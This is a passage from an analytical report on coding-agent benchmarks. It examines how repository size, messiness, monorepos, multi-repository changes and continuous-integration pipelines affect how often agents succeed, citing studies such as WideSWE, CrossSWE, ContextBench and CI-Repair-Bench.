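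The near-perfect scores on the repaired version of Pro, with only about six failures among 642 tasks, are better evidence that the strongest models can handle wide fixes. Pro originally had some 20 to 30 tasks in its widest group. If that whole group survived the repairs, a model would have solved at least 70% of the widest tasks even if all six failures were among them. However, those tasks come with detailed requirements, which sometimes name the files to change. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) found that agents that had to work out the extent of a large refactoring themselves edited fewer files than the developers had.

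## Does a larger or messier codebase lower success on the same task?

Messy code makes agents do more work, but in the most direct experiment it barely changed how many tests they passed. It is still unclear whether size alone lowers success, because the experiments that kept the task the same also kept the repository roughly the same size.

To answer this question, researchers have to keep the required change the same and vary only the code around it. For example, the fix for the web shop's comma bug is one line whether the shop has five files or five thousand, and whether its developers named the function `parse_price` or `_pp2`. If an agent fixes the bug less often in the larger or messier codebase, the surrounding code must be the reason.

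Comparing different repositories can't isolate the effect of codebase size or messiness, because repositories also differ in their issues, tests and language, and models have had more exposure to some projects than others. On SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues found that every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while some models solved more than half in others. They suggest that complex code, documentation or the type of problem could explain the spread, but their results can't separate these causes. Al-Haque and Johnson's finding that repository features predict success has the same weakness.

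### The same task in clean and messy code

For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), Trivedi and Schmitt built pairs of repositories that behave alike but differ in cleanliness. They both work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, a tool that checks code against rules for style and maintainability. They counted the version with fewer SonarQube violations as the cleaner one.

The study used six pairs of codebases, each containing a cleaner and a messier version of the same project. For three private SonarSource projects, agents started with clean code and made it worse by duplicating logic, folding small functions into large ones and adding dead code. For three public projects, agents started with the existing code and repaired violations. The agents ran each project's tests while editing to check that its behaviour had not changed. In one private project, the number of violations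 rose from 94 to 2,825. In commons-bcel, a public library for working with compiled Java programs, it fell from 2,711 to 694.

Trivedi and Schmitt then wrote 33 tasks and ran Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten times on each version of each task, for a total of 660 runs. The descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the code itself. The table shows how results in the cleaner version differed from those in the messier one, so a minus sign means that the figure was lower in clean code:

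| Type of task | Tasks | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Repeat visits to edited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in one tangled function or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Work across several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Controls, in code that was the same in both versions | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| All | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in clean code and 92.1% in messy code. In clean code it read 7.1% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited about a third less often. (The 75% drop among the controls comes from three repeat visits on a single task.)

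The difference of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. In individual projects, it ranged from 5.0 points in favour of the cleaner version to 6.5 points in favour of the messier one. By a rough calculation from the six projects, the true average could be from about 3.5 points in favour of clean code to 5.5 points in favour of messy code. The study is good evidence that this kind of mess doesn't lower success by ten points, but it can't rule out a drop of two or three.

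The measure also gives partial credit, which a resolve rate does not. An agent that overlooks one caller and fails one of 20 tests scores 95% here but zero under SWE-bench's rule, so messy code could lower the resolve rate while barely changing this score. Trivedi and Schmitt didn't check whether patches broke the repository's existing tests, although that is the damage you would most expect in tangled code. They also discarded the 9.7% of runs more than 50% away from the median for their task and version. If messy code sometimes made the agent take far longer than usual, this filter would have removed some of those runs.

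Token savings varied by task. Excluding the controls, agents used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11. A follow-up looked again at four of the pairs. In the original runs, agents had used 29% fewer tokens on the cleaner version of one project and between 1% and 5% more on the cleaner versions of the other three. After the researchers evened out the comments in the two versions, agents used fewer tokens on the cleaner version in three of the four pairs.

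Two tasks suggest why cleaning up code helps in some places and not in others. In commons-bcel, the agent had to add a note to the program's output. The messier version handled this output in two functions, each hundreds of lines long. The cleaner version split each function into about ten named helpers, so the agent found the right place with a text search and used 35% fewer tokens. In Genie, a system for running data-processing jobs, the agent had to limit the number of active jobs. The clean-up had left the central logic unchanged but spread the surrounding work over more methods, so the agent had more to read and used 8% more tokens.

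### Decoys and disguises

Two other experiments rewrote the code around existing benchmark tasks. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. To make each variant of a task, a program picked three of 14 kinds of rewrite that leave the code's behaviour unchanged. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of a condition. Others add decoys, such as an unused method with a name from the issue, which an agent also finds when it searches for that name.

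The experiment covered 16 combinations of four models, two scaffolds and both benchmarks. Resolve rates fell by up to 6.7 points, with statistically significant drops in six combinations. Token costs rose by up to 23.0%, sometimes with little change in the resolve rate. A small group of tasks accounted for most of the harm. These results are compatible with Trivedi and Schmitt's, since most effects of this size could have gone undetected in their sample. But the experiment is partly a stress test, because real projects rarely contain decoys named after the issue an agent has to fix.

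Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found larger drops when they disguised the repositories in Verified. They renamed files, classes and functions consistently, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered definitions within files, rewrote the code near the fix and reworded the issue. Four models' resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them more than any other single change. The agents also took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra ones were spent exploring the repository.

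Odd names might make code harder to follow, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release. The agents again needed more effort, but their resolve rates held steady. The drop on Verified is therefore probably due more to memory of the tasks than to harder code. Chen and colleagues also questioned each model about Verified before showing it any code, and found clear signs of leaked details on more than 65% of the tasks.

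### Finding the right code

A larger repository should matter mainly because it makes the relevant code harder to find. *ContextBench* (2026) measures how well agents find this code on 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories. For each task, experienced developers marked the code that someone would need to see to solve it. Recall is the share of the marked code that the agent looked at, and precision is the share of the code it looked at that was marked.

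If a change to the web shop requires four files and the agent opens five, including three of the four, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. Opening every file in the shop would raise recall to 100%, but precision would fall sharply and the context window might fill up.

The table gives results for four models in the same simple scaffold on a subset of 500 tasks:

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
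|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 67% | 59% | 37% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 71% | 61% | 30% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 69% | 40% | 49% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 75% | 31% | 53% | 36.4% |

Even the best of these 2025 models missed more than a quarter of the files it needed. The tasks are harder than usual because the selection favoured issues that few agents had solved and whose fixes were spread across the code. Models that found more of the needed files also solved more tasks, but four models are too few to show that better searching was the reason, since a stronger model may be better at both searching and writing patches.

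More elaborate search tools made little difference. GPT-5 solved between 45.2% and 51.2% of the tasks in five scaffolds, and 47.2% in the simplest, which offers only ordinary shell commands. Some of the loss also came after the search, when all four models left out relevant code they had found as they prepared the final patch. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 left out more than twice as much as the other two.

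These results are averages over all the repositories, so they don't show whether recall falls as repositories grow. The builders also gave GPT-5 only the code they had marked and let it attempt several patches, to check whether that code was enough. Comparing its success rate in this condition with its rate in the full repository would measure how much the rest of the code lowers success.

Agents also struggle to find the right function within a file. In *RepoNav*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to name the files and functions that needed changing in 560 Python tasks. When the models had only shell commands, their top five guesses included every correct file on 73.3% of the tasks, but every correct function on only 44.1%. Part of this gap is expected, because a fix in one file may change several functions. But when agents failed to name the right function, they had reached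 the right file and chosen the wrong function in 44% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. They often chose a prominent function near the right one without checking the others.

Chai and colleagues then gave the agents a short outline of each promising file, with a tool for listing everything defined in it. The function score rose from 48.4% with an ordinary code search to 55.7%. The gain was greater in longer files, where it reached 8.2 points. A repository with a few enormous files may therefore be harder to work in than a larger one with short, well-named files, which fits the commons-bcel example. But the agents did not write patches, so it is unclear how many more issues the outlines would help them resolve.

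### Private code

Companies' own code is often large and messy, and models are unlikely to have seen it in training. Pro's commercial set is the largest test of such code among these studies.

Its best score was less than half the best public score, but the commercial runs probably had the two-dollar limit and the best public runs did not. The cost-limited public results from Deng and colleagues are therefore the fairer comparison:

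| Model | Public set, with the two-dollar limit | Commercial set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Every model did worse on the commercial set. Claude Opus 4.1's drop could be due to chance, but GPT-5's drop at high effort is too large for that. If the commercial runs had no cost limit after all, the real gaps are much larger, such as 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

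Even a large gap would not show that private code itself lowers success, because the two sets contain different tasks from different repositories. Success varies so much between public repositories that choosing different ones could change the average by several points. Disguising the commercial repositories, as Chen and colleagues did with Verified, would not help either, because the models have not memorized them. A better test would compare similar tasks written for public and private projects of the same size and kind.

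Agents also scored low on private code in a newer benchmark. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) covers ten tasks from codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. The company ran eight combinations of model and scaffold eight times on each task. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did best, succeeding in 38.8% of its runs, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 33.8%. With only ten tasks, a single task can change an agent's score by up to ten points, so the ranking is uncertain. Specific Labs also chose the codebases and tasks itself, and because it licenses private code, it has an interest in showing that such code is a distinctive test.

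Real-SWE's scores are far below the near-perfect scores on the repaired version of Pro, but the tasks differ in more than whether the code is private. In one Real-SWE task, invoices are going out without tax. The agent has to apply a different tax rule for each business, send the details of some invoices to an outside tax service, and report each sale to that service once the customer has paid. Specific Labs also describes its prompts as "slightly underspecified", while Pro's include a list of requirements. The low scores could come from the missing details or the outside services as much as from the unfamiliar code.

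### Pull requests in large repositories

Records of agents' everyday work cover far more repositories than any benchmark, but they don't hold the task fixed. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined how long agents' pull requests waited before someone merged or closed them. About two-fifths of the variation lay between repositories, meaning some were consistently faster than others, after Russo accounted for the pull request, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language and activity.

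Adding codebase size and age to the analysis explained less than 1% of these differences between the 392 repositories, and so less than half a percent of the total variation. Russo also looked at six other outcomes, including rejection and the number of review rounds. Size and age explained the most variation in merge conflicts, at 11.5% of the remaining variation between repositories.

This is evidence against a strong effect of repository size on how projects handle agents' work, but it is only weak evidence about whether the code was correct. More than half of the merged pull requests in the wider dataset were accepted within six minutes, often without any review. Developers may also give agents easier tasks in large repositories, which would hide an effect of size. Russo measured size by disk use, which includes images and data as well as code.

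Repository size has a clearer association with what reviewers write. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. About 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the change. For example, one reviewer told an agent to use `rootedParentOf`, a function in a file the agent had not touched. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher in a repository with ten times as many code files, which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%.

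Most of the rise was between small repositories, with fewer than about 300 code files, and mid-sized ones, with up to about 3,000. The estimate for larger repositories was too imprecise to show whether the rise continued. Farrag's automatic method also missed about two-fifths of the relevant comments on agents' pull requests, and the rise was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the method's errors.

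Reviewers named more code outside the change in larger repositories, but the rise was almost the same for pull requests with no sign of agent use in the same repositories. This gives little reason to think that size is a special problem for agents. Agents may see a smaller part of a larger repository and overlook functions they should reuse, but reviewers also have more code to point to, whoever wrote the change. A patch that draws such a comment could still succeed on a benchmark, because an agent that rewrites an existing function instead of reusing it can pass every hidden test.

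## Monorepos and changes that span several repositories

Some companies keep the code for most of their products in a monorepo, a single repository that holds many packages and usually has a shared build system. Others split related code over several repositories, so one feature may need changes in two or three of them. On two 2026 benchmarks of changes that span several repositories, the best agents solved 42.5% and 58.5% of the tasks. Most of the difficulty seems to come from having more work to get right, and there is little evidence that coordinating the work across repositories adds to it. The evidence on monorepos is more limited because it comes from companies that tested agents on their own private code.

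### What a monorepo changes

Monorepos can be far larger than the repositories in public benchmarks. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of code-review agents, reports an average of more than 100,000 source files in two company monorepos, compared with about 3,000 in open-source repositories.

A monorepo also lets a developer change a function and everything that uses it in one step. Suppose the web shop's price function, cart, invoices and catalogue are separate packages in the same monorepo. When the function gains a second argument, one change can update all four packages, and the maintainers merge either all of it or none of it.

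Running every test for every change would take too much computing, so the CI system uses the shared build rules, which record which packages depend on which, to select the tests a change might affect. At Google, developers usually start with tests close to the code they edited. Google's testing platform then runs every test in the monorepo that depends on the change, as Ziftci, Greene and colleagues explain in *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026). An agent that forgets the catalogue would probably see one of the catalogue's tests fail at that stage, even if it had never opened the package.

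Now suppose the price function has its own repository, and the shop uses a published version of it. The agent adds the argument, and all the tests in the function's repository pass. The shop doesn't break until someone there updates to the new version, which takes another pull request. Because the two changes merge at different times, the function may also have to accept old calls for a while. The agent has less code to search than in a monorepo, but it may get no warning that it has missed something.

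### Evidence from Google and Meta

No public benchmark appears to compare agents on matched tasks in monorepos and ordinary repositories. The most direct evidence comes from five company studies, three from Google and two from Meta. The Google studies are *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025), *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) and a study by Ziftci and colleagues. The Meta studies are *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) and *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026).

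| Study | Model | What the agent starts from | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rondon and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | A person's bug report | 78 | 25.6%, best of 20 attempts |
| Rondon and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | An automated bug report | 100 | 73%, best of 20 attempts |
| Cambronero and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A person's bug report | 174 | 11% |
| Ziftci and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, trained further on Google's code | A test that fails on a developer's new change | 195 | 67.2%, judged by developers |
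| Maddila and colleagues | Llama | A failing test in merged code | 123 | 42.3% |
| Jha and colleagues | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | A developer's request to an AI assistant | 132 | 42.9% to 58.2% |

The two Google studies that used Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that success depends heavily on what the agent is given at the start. The model fixed 11% of the bugs that people had reported, while a version with extra training correctly fixed 67% of the test failures. For the test failures, the agent had the failing test, its error log and the change that had caused the failure, and it could rerun the test after each edit. The extra training and different grading account for some of the gap, but both agents worked in the same monorepo, so its size alone can't explain the 11%. That rate is also close to the 13.5% that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on Pro's public set under the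 two-dollar limit.

Rondon and colleagues give the clearest sign that searching a monorepo was difficult. Among its failed runs, the agent had edited the correct file in 53.8% of those on automated reports, which usually explain how to reproduce the bug, but in only 3.5% of those on reports written by people. In a wider sample of Google's bugs, only 18% of the reports contained at least two terms that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. With few names to search for, an agent has little to help it narrow down an enormous codebase. However, the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, and its search tool returned at most five files per query.

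Better tools and guidance seem to help with this. Jha and colleagues gave agents notes by Meta's developers on the build system and coding conventions. The notes raised the solve rate by 6.4 points when the agent had basic tools, but didn't raise it when the agent had about three times as many tools, including better ones for navigating the code.

These studies all leave out some of the changes that make monorepos distinctive. Rondon and colleagues excluded fixes of 150 lines or more. Cambronero and colleagues excluded bugs in files that more than 31 groups of tests depended on, which rules out the most widely used code. Ziftci and colleagues' agent skips any change that covers more than 100 files or 1,000 lines. In Jha and colleagues' set, the median change covers two files and 39 lines. The studies show that agents can make modest fixes inside a monorepo, but not whether they can update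 a function that hundreds of packages use.

A public comparison would be hard to build, partly because a company can't easily restore its monorepo to an earlier date. Jha and colleagues write that Meta's code search covers mainly the current code and that old versions of tools expire after 30 days to a year. They therefore undo a developer's change in the current code and ask the agent to make it again. As the code changes, fewer old changes can be undone cleanly, so they have to keep replacing the tasks.

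### One request, several repositories

The closest public test is *WideSWE*, released in September 2026, in which an agent must complete one request by changing several repositories. *WideSWE* takes its tasks from a search of 1.7 million pull requests for ones that referred to related repositories. It has 60 bug fixes and 60 features, of which 107 need changes in two repositories and 13 in three. In 96 of the tasks, one repository relies on something that another provides. In the other 24, several repositories need the same behaviour, for example because they hold versions of a library for different programming languages. The median reference patch changes 13 files and 416 lines, including tests and documentation.

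The agent gets all the target repositories in one workspace, along with up to 20 related ones, and has to work out which need changes. As in a monorepo, the agent can see all the code, but each repository keeps its own tests. A task counts as solved only if every target repository passes all its hidden tests.

WideSWE also loosened or removed overly strict tests in 88 of the 120 tasks. One test, for example, required a particular type of error with the words "generator must be" in its message, and the revised test still requires that type but not the wording. Two people checked each revision against the original request, so overly strict tests probably explain fewer failures on WideSWE than on the original Pro.

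They ran seven combinations of model and scaffold once on each task:

| Model and scaffold | Bug fixes solved | Features solved | All tasks solved | Repositories passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex CLI | 41.67% | 43.33% | 42.50% | 63.64% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 48.33% | 26.67% | 37.50% | 56.92% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41.67% | 28.33% | 35.00% | 55.34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 33.33% | 31.67% | 32.50% | 56.92% |
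| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 38.33% | 15.00% | 26.67% | 47.83% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 30.00% | 10.00% | 20.00% | 39.92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 21.67% | 0.00% | 10.83% | 15.81% |

The best combination fixed at least one target repository in 83% of the tasks but fixed all of them in only 42.5%. In 48 of its 69 failures, one repository passed all its fail-to-pass tests while another did not.

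### How the agents fail

WideSWE's builders sorted the failures into three types by reading the patches and trajectories. For GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI, the shares were:

- **Missed scope, 37.68%.** The agent did not realise that a repository needed a change. Sentry, a company that makes error-monitoring software, wanted the same rule in its Go, Python and Ruby libraries. The agent decided that the task concerned only Go and left the other two alone.
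- **Recognised but undelivered, 2.90%.** The agent knew about a change and never made it. In one task, it traced the fault to a call in one repository but edited only the other.
- **Failed after editing, 59.42%.** The agent changed every target repository, but at least one still failed its tests.

A change can fail even when the repositories are consistent with each other, as happened in a Sentry task. One program sends details of a Java error to another, called Symbolicator, which makes them readable. The task required a structured record, with one field for the type of error and an optional one for the module it came from. The agent instead changed the sender to transmit a single piece of text and Symbolicator to expect one. All 18 tests in its local run of Symbolicator's suite passed, because none sent a structured record to the new field. The hidden tests did send one, and Symbolicator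 rejected it.

However, not all failures after editing are coordination failures. In another Sentry task, the agent edited both the Python and Ruby repositories but missed one of the places in the Python code that needed the change, a mistake an agent can also make when working in a single repository.

The pattern also depends on the model. In 52.34% of its failures, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the changes it needed to make but did not deliver them. In one task, it planned to compress the data one program sent and make another program accept the compressed data, but then made 113 read or search calls without writing either part.

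The scaffold mattered too. GPT-5.6-sol solved 42.5% of the tasks in Codex CLI and 32.5% in Claude Code, although Claude Code made about 55% more requests to the model. WideSWE illustrates the gap with a task in which the model stopped after finishing one repository in Claude Code, but in Codex CLI went back to the request and found that another repository needed work. That example is probably not typical, because the published shares imply that the agent missed part of the scope in about 26 tasks with Codex CLI and 25 with Claude Code. Failures after editing account for the whole difference, with about 41 in Codex CLI and 55 in Claude Code. With only one run per task, chance may explain part of the gap.

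### Whether coordination has a cost of its own

The compounding formula used earlier for edits can also be applied to repositories. The best combination passed its tests in 63.64% of the target repositories, and each task has 2.1 target repositories on average. If success in one repository were independent of success in another, this combination would have solved about 39% of the tasks, but it solved 42.5%. The other six combinations also exceeded the formula's predictions, by two to nine percentage points.

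This result doesn't rule out a separate penalty for coordination. The 63.64% rate comes from runs in which the agent was already handling several repositories, so if coordination made each repository harder to fix, both that rate and the prediction based on it would already be lower. The small excess over the formula's prediction shows only that fixes to repositories in the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

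The three-repository tasks don't show a coordination penalty either. The best combination solved 43% of the two-repository tasks and 38% of the three-repository ones, and WideSWE suggests that coordination may get harder as repositories are added. But the agent passed 66.67% of the individual repositories in the three-repository tasks, and if those passes were independent, it would be expected to solve only 30% of the tasks. The sample is also small, since the 38% represents five tasks out of 13.

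A more useful comparison is with an agent that works on one repository at a time. WideSWE tested this with GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI on 89 tasks whose prompts made sense in both settings. In the joint condition, one run handled the whole workspace. In the separate condition, each target repository had its own run with the same prompt, and the task counted as solved only if every run succeeded.

| | Joint run | Separate runs |
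|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes solved (of 29) | 10 | 13 |
| Features solved (of 60) | 26 | 19 |
| All tasks solved (of 89) | 36 | 32 |
| Repositories passed (of 191) | 118 | 116 |
| Average model requests per task | 94.7 | 296.6 |

If handling several repositories at once hurt results much more than it helped, the separate runs should have passed clearly more repositories. They passed two fewer, even though each run had its own full budget and the agent did not have to work out which repositories needed changes, because it saw only one that did.

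The opposite results for bug fixes and features are less certain. WideSWE suggests that a narrow view helps an agent find a defect, while adding a feature requires it to see how the repositories fit together. This is plausible, but only five bug fixes and 15 features had different outcomes in the two conditions. Differences this small could easily arise by chance, especially with one run per condition.

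The joint runs failed in 73 repositories. They had left 20 of these untouched, and separate runs fixed 12 of those. In the other 53, the joint runs had made changes that didn't work, and separate runs fixed only five. Working separately therefore seems to help mainly with repositories that a joint run leaves untouched. On the Sentry task that needed the same rule in Go, Python and Ruby, for instance, the separate runs completed all three.

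Joint runs benefit from access to related code. In a task from Ansible, a tool for automating servers, one repository had to read records that another stored. In the joint run, the agent looked up the table names and used the right field, `started_at`. In the separate run, the agent could not see the other repository, so it guessed, using the wrong table and a field called `started`. The totals may thus be nearly equal because the benefit of seeing all the repositories offsets the difficulty of handling several at once.

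Fixing an issue can require understanding code in other repositories even when the patch changes only one. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 issues that require information from related repositories or other linked material. GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 46.2% of these with its usual instructions and 55.2% when the prompt encouraged it to search the web. Some of its failures therefore seem to have come from not searching widely enough, although the prompt also changed other parts of its workflow.

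### A second test with both halves required

*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, checks more strictly that every repository's change is necessary. It tests each possible combination of old and fixed repositories and keeps a task only if the target tests fail until all the fixes are in place. This left 171 tasks, 165 of which involve two repositories. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest of five models, at 58.5%. This is well above the best WideSWE score, but the models are newer and the agent's job is narrower. The workspace contains only the task's repositories, and the prompt specifies what they must do together.

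Chen, Shi and colleagues then split the two-repository tasks into 330 one-sided tasks, in which both repositories were present but the agent had to change only one:

| Model | One side | Both sides, predicted by the formula | Both sides, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.6% | 42% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.8% | 38% | 52.6% |

Here the rate for one side comes from separate runs, so the prediction does not include any penalty for joint work. Both models did far better than the formula predicts. An agent that can complete one half of a task can usually complete the other, probably because both halves share the main obstacle, such as understanding the request. Requiring both halves lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by only six points, so a large coordination penalty on top of the extra work is unlikely.

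That conclusion depends on how Chen, Shi and colleagues set up the one-sided tasks, which they do not fully explain. The original tests fail unless both repositories are fixed, so the evaluators must have either supplied the developers' fix for the other side or used different tests. If they supplied the fix only at scoring, the agent had to guess the format the developers had chosen. In the joint task, it could choose its own format as long as the two sides matched. The one-sided tasks would then be harder than they look, and the six points would understate the difficulty that joint work adds.

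The failures give this possibility some support. Chen, Shi and colleagues attribute 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures to inconsistencies between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces. That is about 18% of all the tasks, three times the six-point gap. Some of those patches may have had other faults, and an agent that edits only one side can also misunderstand the other side's interface. To test this, researchers could rerun the one-sided tasks and show the agent the developers' fix for the other repository. The agent would then have a working interface to match, and any remaining gap would better measure how much harder it is to build both sides at once.

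## Continuous integration as the test of a patch

Continuous integration (CI) exposes defects that hidden tests miss, but it also makes an agent's work harder. When researchers checked patches that had counted as resolved against all of a project's tests instead of a few chosen files, about one in 13 failed. It is less clear how much harder CI makes the work, because the main benchmark of CI repair used small or old models and gave each a single attempt.

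### What a pipeline checks

Many projects run their pipeline on GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service. Files in the repository define one or more workflows. Each workflow consists of jobs, which run on separate virtual machines, and each job carries out a list of steps in order. A new pull request usually starts the workflows automatically, and a job normally stops at its first failing step. SWE-bench tasks keep only part of this:

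| Stage | What it checks | In a SWE-bench task |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A clean machine has the right language version and system libraries | Prepared in advance |
| Dependencies | The packages install together without conflicts | Installed in advance |
| Build | The code compiles | Only as far as the tests need it |
| Formatting and linting | The code follows the project's rules on layout, unused code and style | Left out |
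| Type checking | Functions take and return the kinds of value they declare | Left out |
| Tests | The project's test suite passes | Only the test files that the developers changed |
| Other platforms | The same jobs pass on other operating systems and language versions | One environment only |

Suppose the web shop starts listing some goods as "on request", and a user reports that `parse_price("on request")` crashes when it should return no price. The agent writes this fix:

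```python
import re

def parse_price(text: str) -> float:
    match text:
        case "on request":
            return None
        case _:
            return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The hidden tests check "on request" and a few ordinary prices on Python 3.12. They all pass, so the task counts as resolved. The shop's pipeline, however, finds four faults:

- The linter reports that nothing uses the `re` import.
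- The type checker reports that a function declared to return a number can return `None`.
- The job for Python 3.9 can't read the file, because Python 3.10 introduced the `match` statement.
- The cart's tests, in a file that the developers' fix didn't touch, fail when the cart tries to add `None` to a total.

The unused import does no harm, so removing it is only extra work. The other three are signs of real defects, since the cart would crash for some customers and the shop wouldn't start on Python 3.9.

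### How many resolved patches fail other tests

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took three agents' passing patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran every available test file in the repository. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed, which lowered the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points. This fits Brand and Denain's warning that the benchmark can miss damage a patch does elsewhere in the code.

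A full pipeline would probably reject more of these patches, because the researchers didn't run linters, type checkers or tests on other platforms. It would still miss some defects, since it can only run the tests a project has. In one SymPy task, creating a point with a certain option off raised a false error about imaginary coordinates. One agent's patch skipped the check whenever the option was off, so the library accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, but the researchers exposed the fault with a new test written by a language model.

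Such tests showed that 29.6% of the agents' passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. Many of the others were harder to judge because the issue did not fully specify the right behaviour.

### Repairing a failed pipeline

*CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) tested whether models could repair pipelines that had already failed. It used 567 failures from 103 popular Python repositories, and the developers had later fixed every failure. For each failure, a model gets the logs, the repository and the workflow file, and it can change dependency lists and settings as well as code. It submits one patch, and the evaluators rerun the workflow on GitHub. The repair succeeds only if every job passes.

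GPT-5-mini repaired 18.9% of the failures, DeepSeek-Coder 15.9%, DeepSeek-Chat 13.2% and GPT-4o-mini 7.9%. Unlike an ordinary coding agent, each model had to follow the same fixed procedure of summarising the logs, picking out suspect lines and writing a patch. None saw the result of its patch or had a second attempt, so the 18.9% is weak evidence of what the best agents can do.

Muna, Rafi and Chen sorted the failures into 12 types, and one failure can belong to several:

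| Type of failure | Occurrences | Repaired by GPT-5-mini | Best of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 121 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Linting | 208 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Test failure | 115 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Runtime error | 85 | 10.6% | 16.5% |
| Syntax error | 68 | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| Failed assertion in a test | 28 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Dependency problem | 148 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Environment | 32 | 3.1% | 9.4% |
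| Configuration | 34 | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| Package installation | 48 | 0% | 2.1% |
| Documentation | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Type checking | 2 | 50% | 50% |

The easier types tend to have clearer error messages. A formatter's output lists the file it would change, and the procedure lets the model run the formatter. When two packages conflict, the log may list both without showing which version to change.

The table probably understates how well the models handle each type of problem, because a repair counts only if the whole workflow passes. Running the formatter should fix most formatting errors, so many of the 78 formatting failures that GPT-5-mini didn't repair probably had another problem too.

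Understanding the logs mattered more than finding the right file. When a keyword search replaced the model's own analysis of the logs, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 18.9% to 10.6%. Finding the right file doesn't explain the differences between models. DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4o-mini both ranked a correct file first in 42.5% of cases, but DeepSeek-Coder repaired twice as many failures.

To save time, the benchmark also keeps only the workflow that failed from each pipeline and omits repeated runs on different operating systems and Python versions. It therefore probably contains few problems like the `match` statement in the shop example. Because every task starts from a failed pipeline, the results don't measure how often an agent's patch for an ordinary issue would fail a pipeline.

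### Learning from a project's earlier repairs

*RETRACE* (Muna, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three CI-Repair-Bench authors, later tested real agents on the same benchmark. It set aside 157 of the earlier repairs as a source of experience and used 408 others for testing.

Past repairs are hard to reuse because a pull request often fixes several problems and includes unrelated changes. RETRACE uses a language model to identify which edits fixed which problem. It works backwards from the final patch and forwards through the commits (the saved steps in a project's history), then reconciles the two accounts. It stores each repair in three forms: the exact edits, a strategy for similar code, and a general pattern that could apply to any repository.

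When a new pipeline fails, RETRACE lists the problems visible in the log and retrieves similar past repairs for each. It also lists problems that have often occurred in the same workflow, because the first failing step may be hiding them. The agent then works through the list, keeping its earlier edits. It can run small checks along the way, but the full workflow runs only once, at the end.

| Agent and model | Failures tested | Without past repairs | With RETRACE |
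|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 408 | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 408 | 23.3% | 32.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 200 | 23.0% | 27.5% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.5 | 200 | 15.5% | 27.5% |

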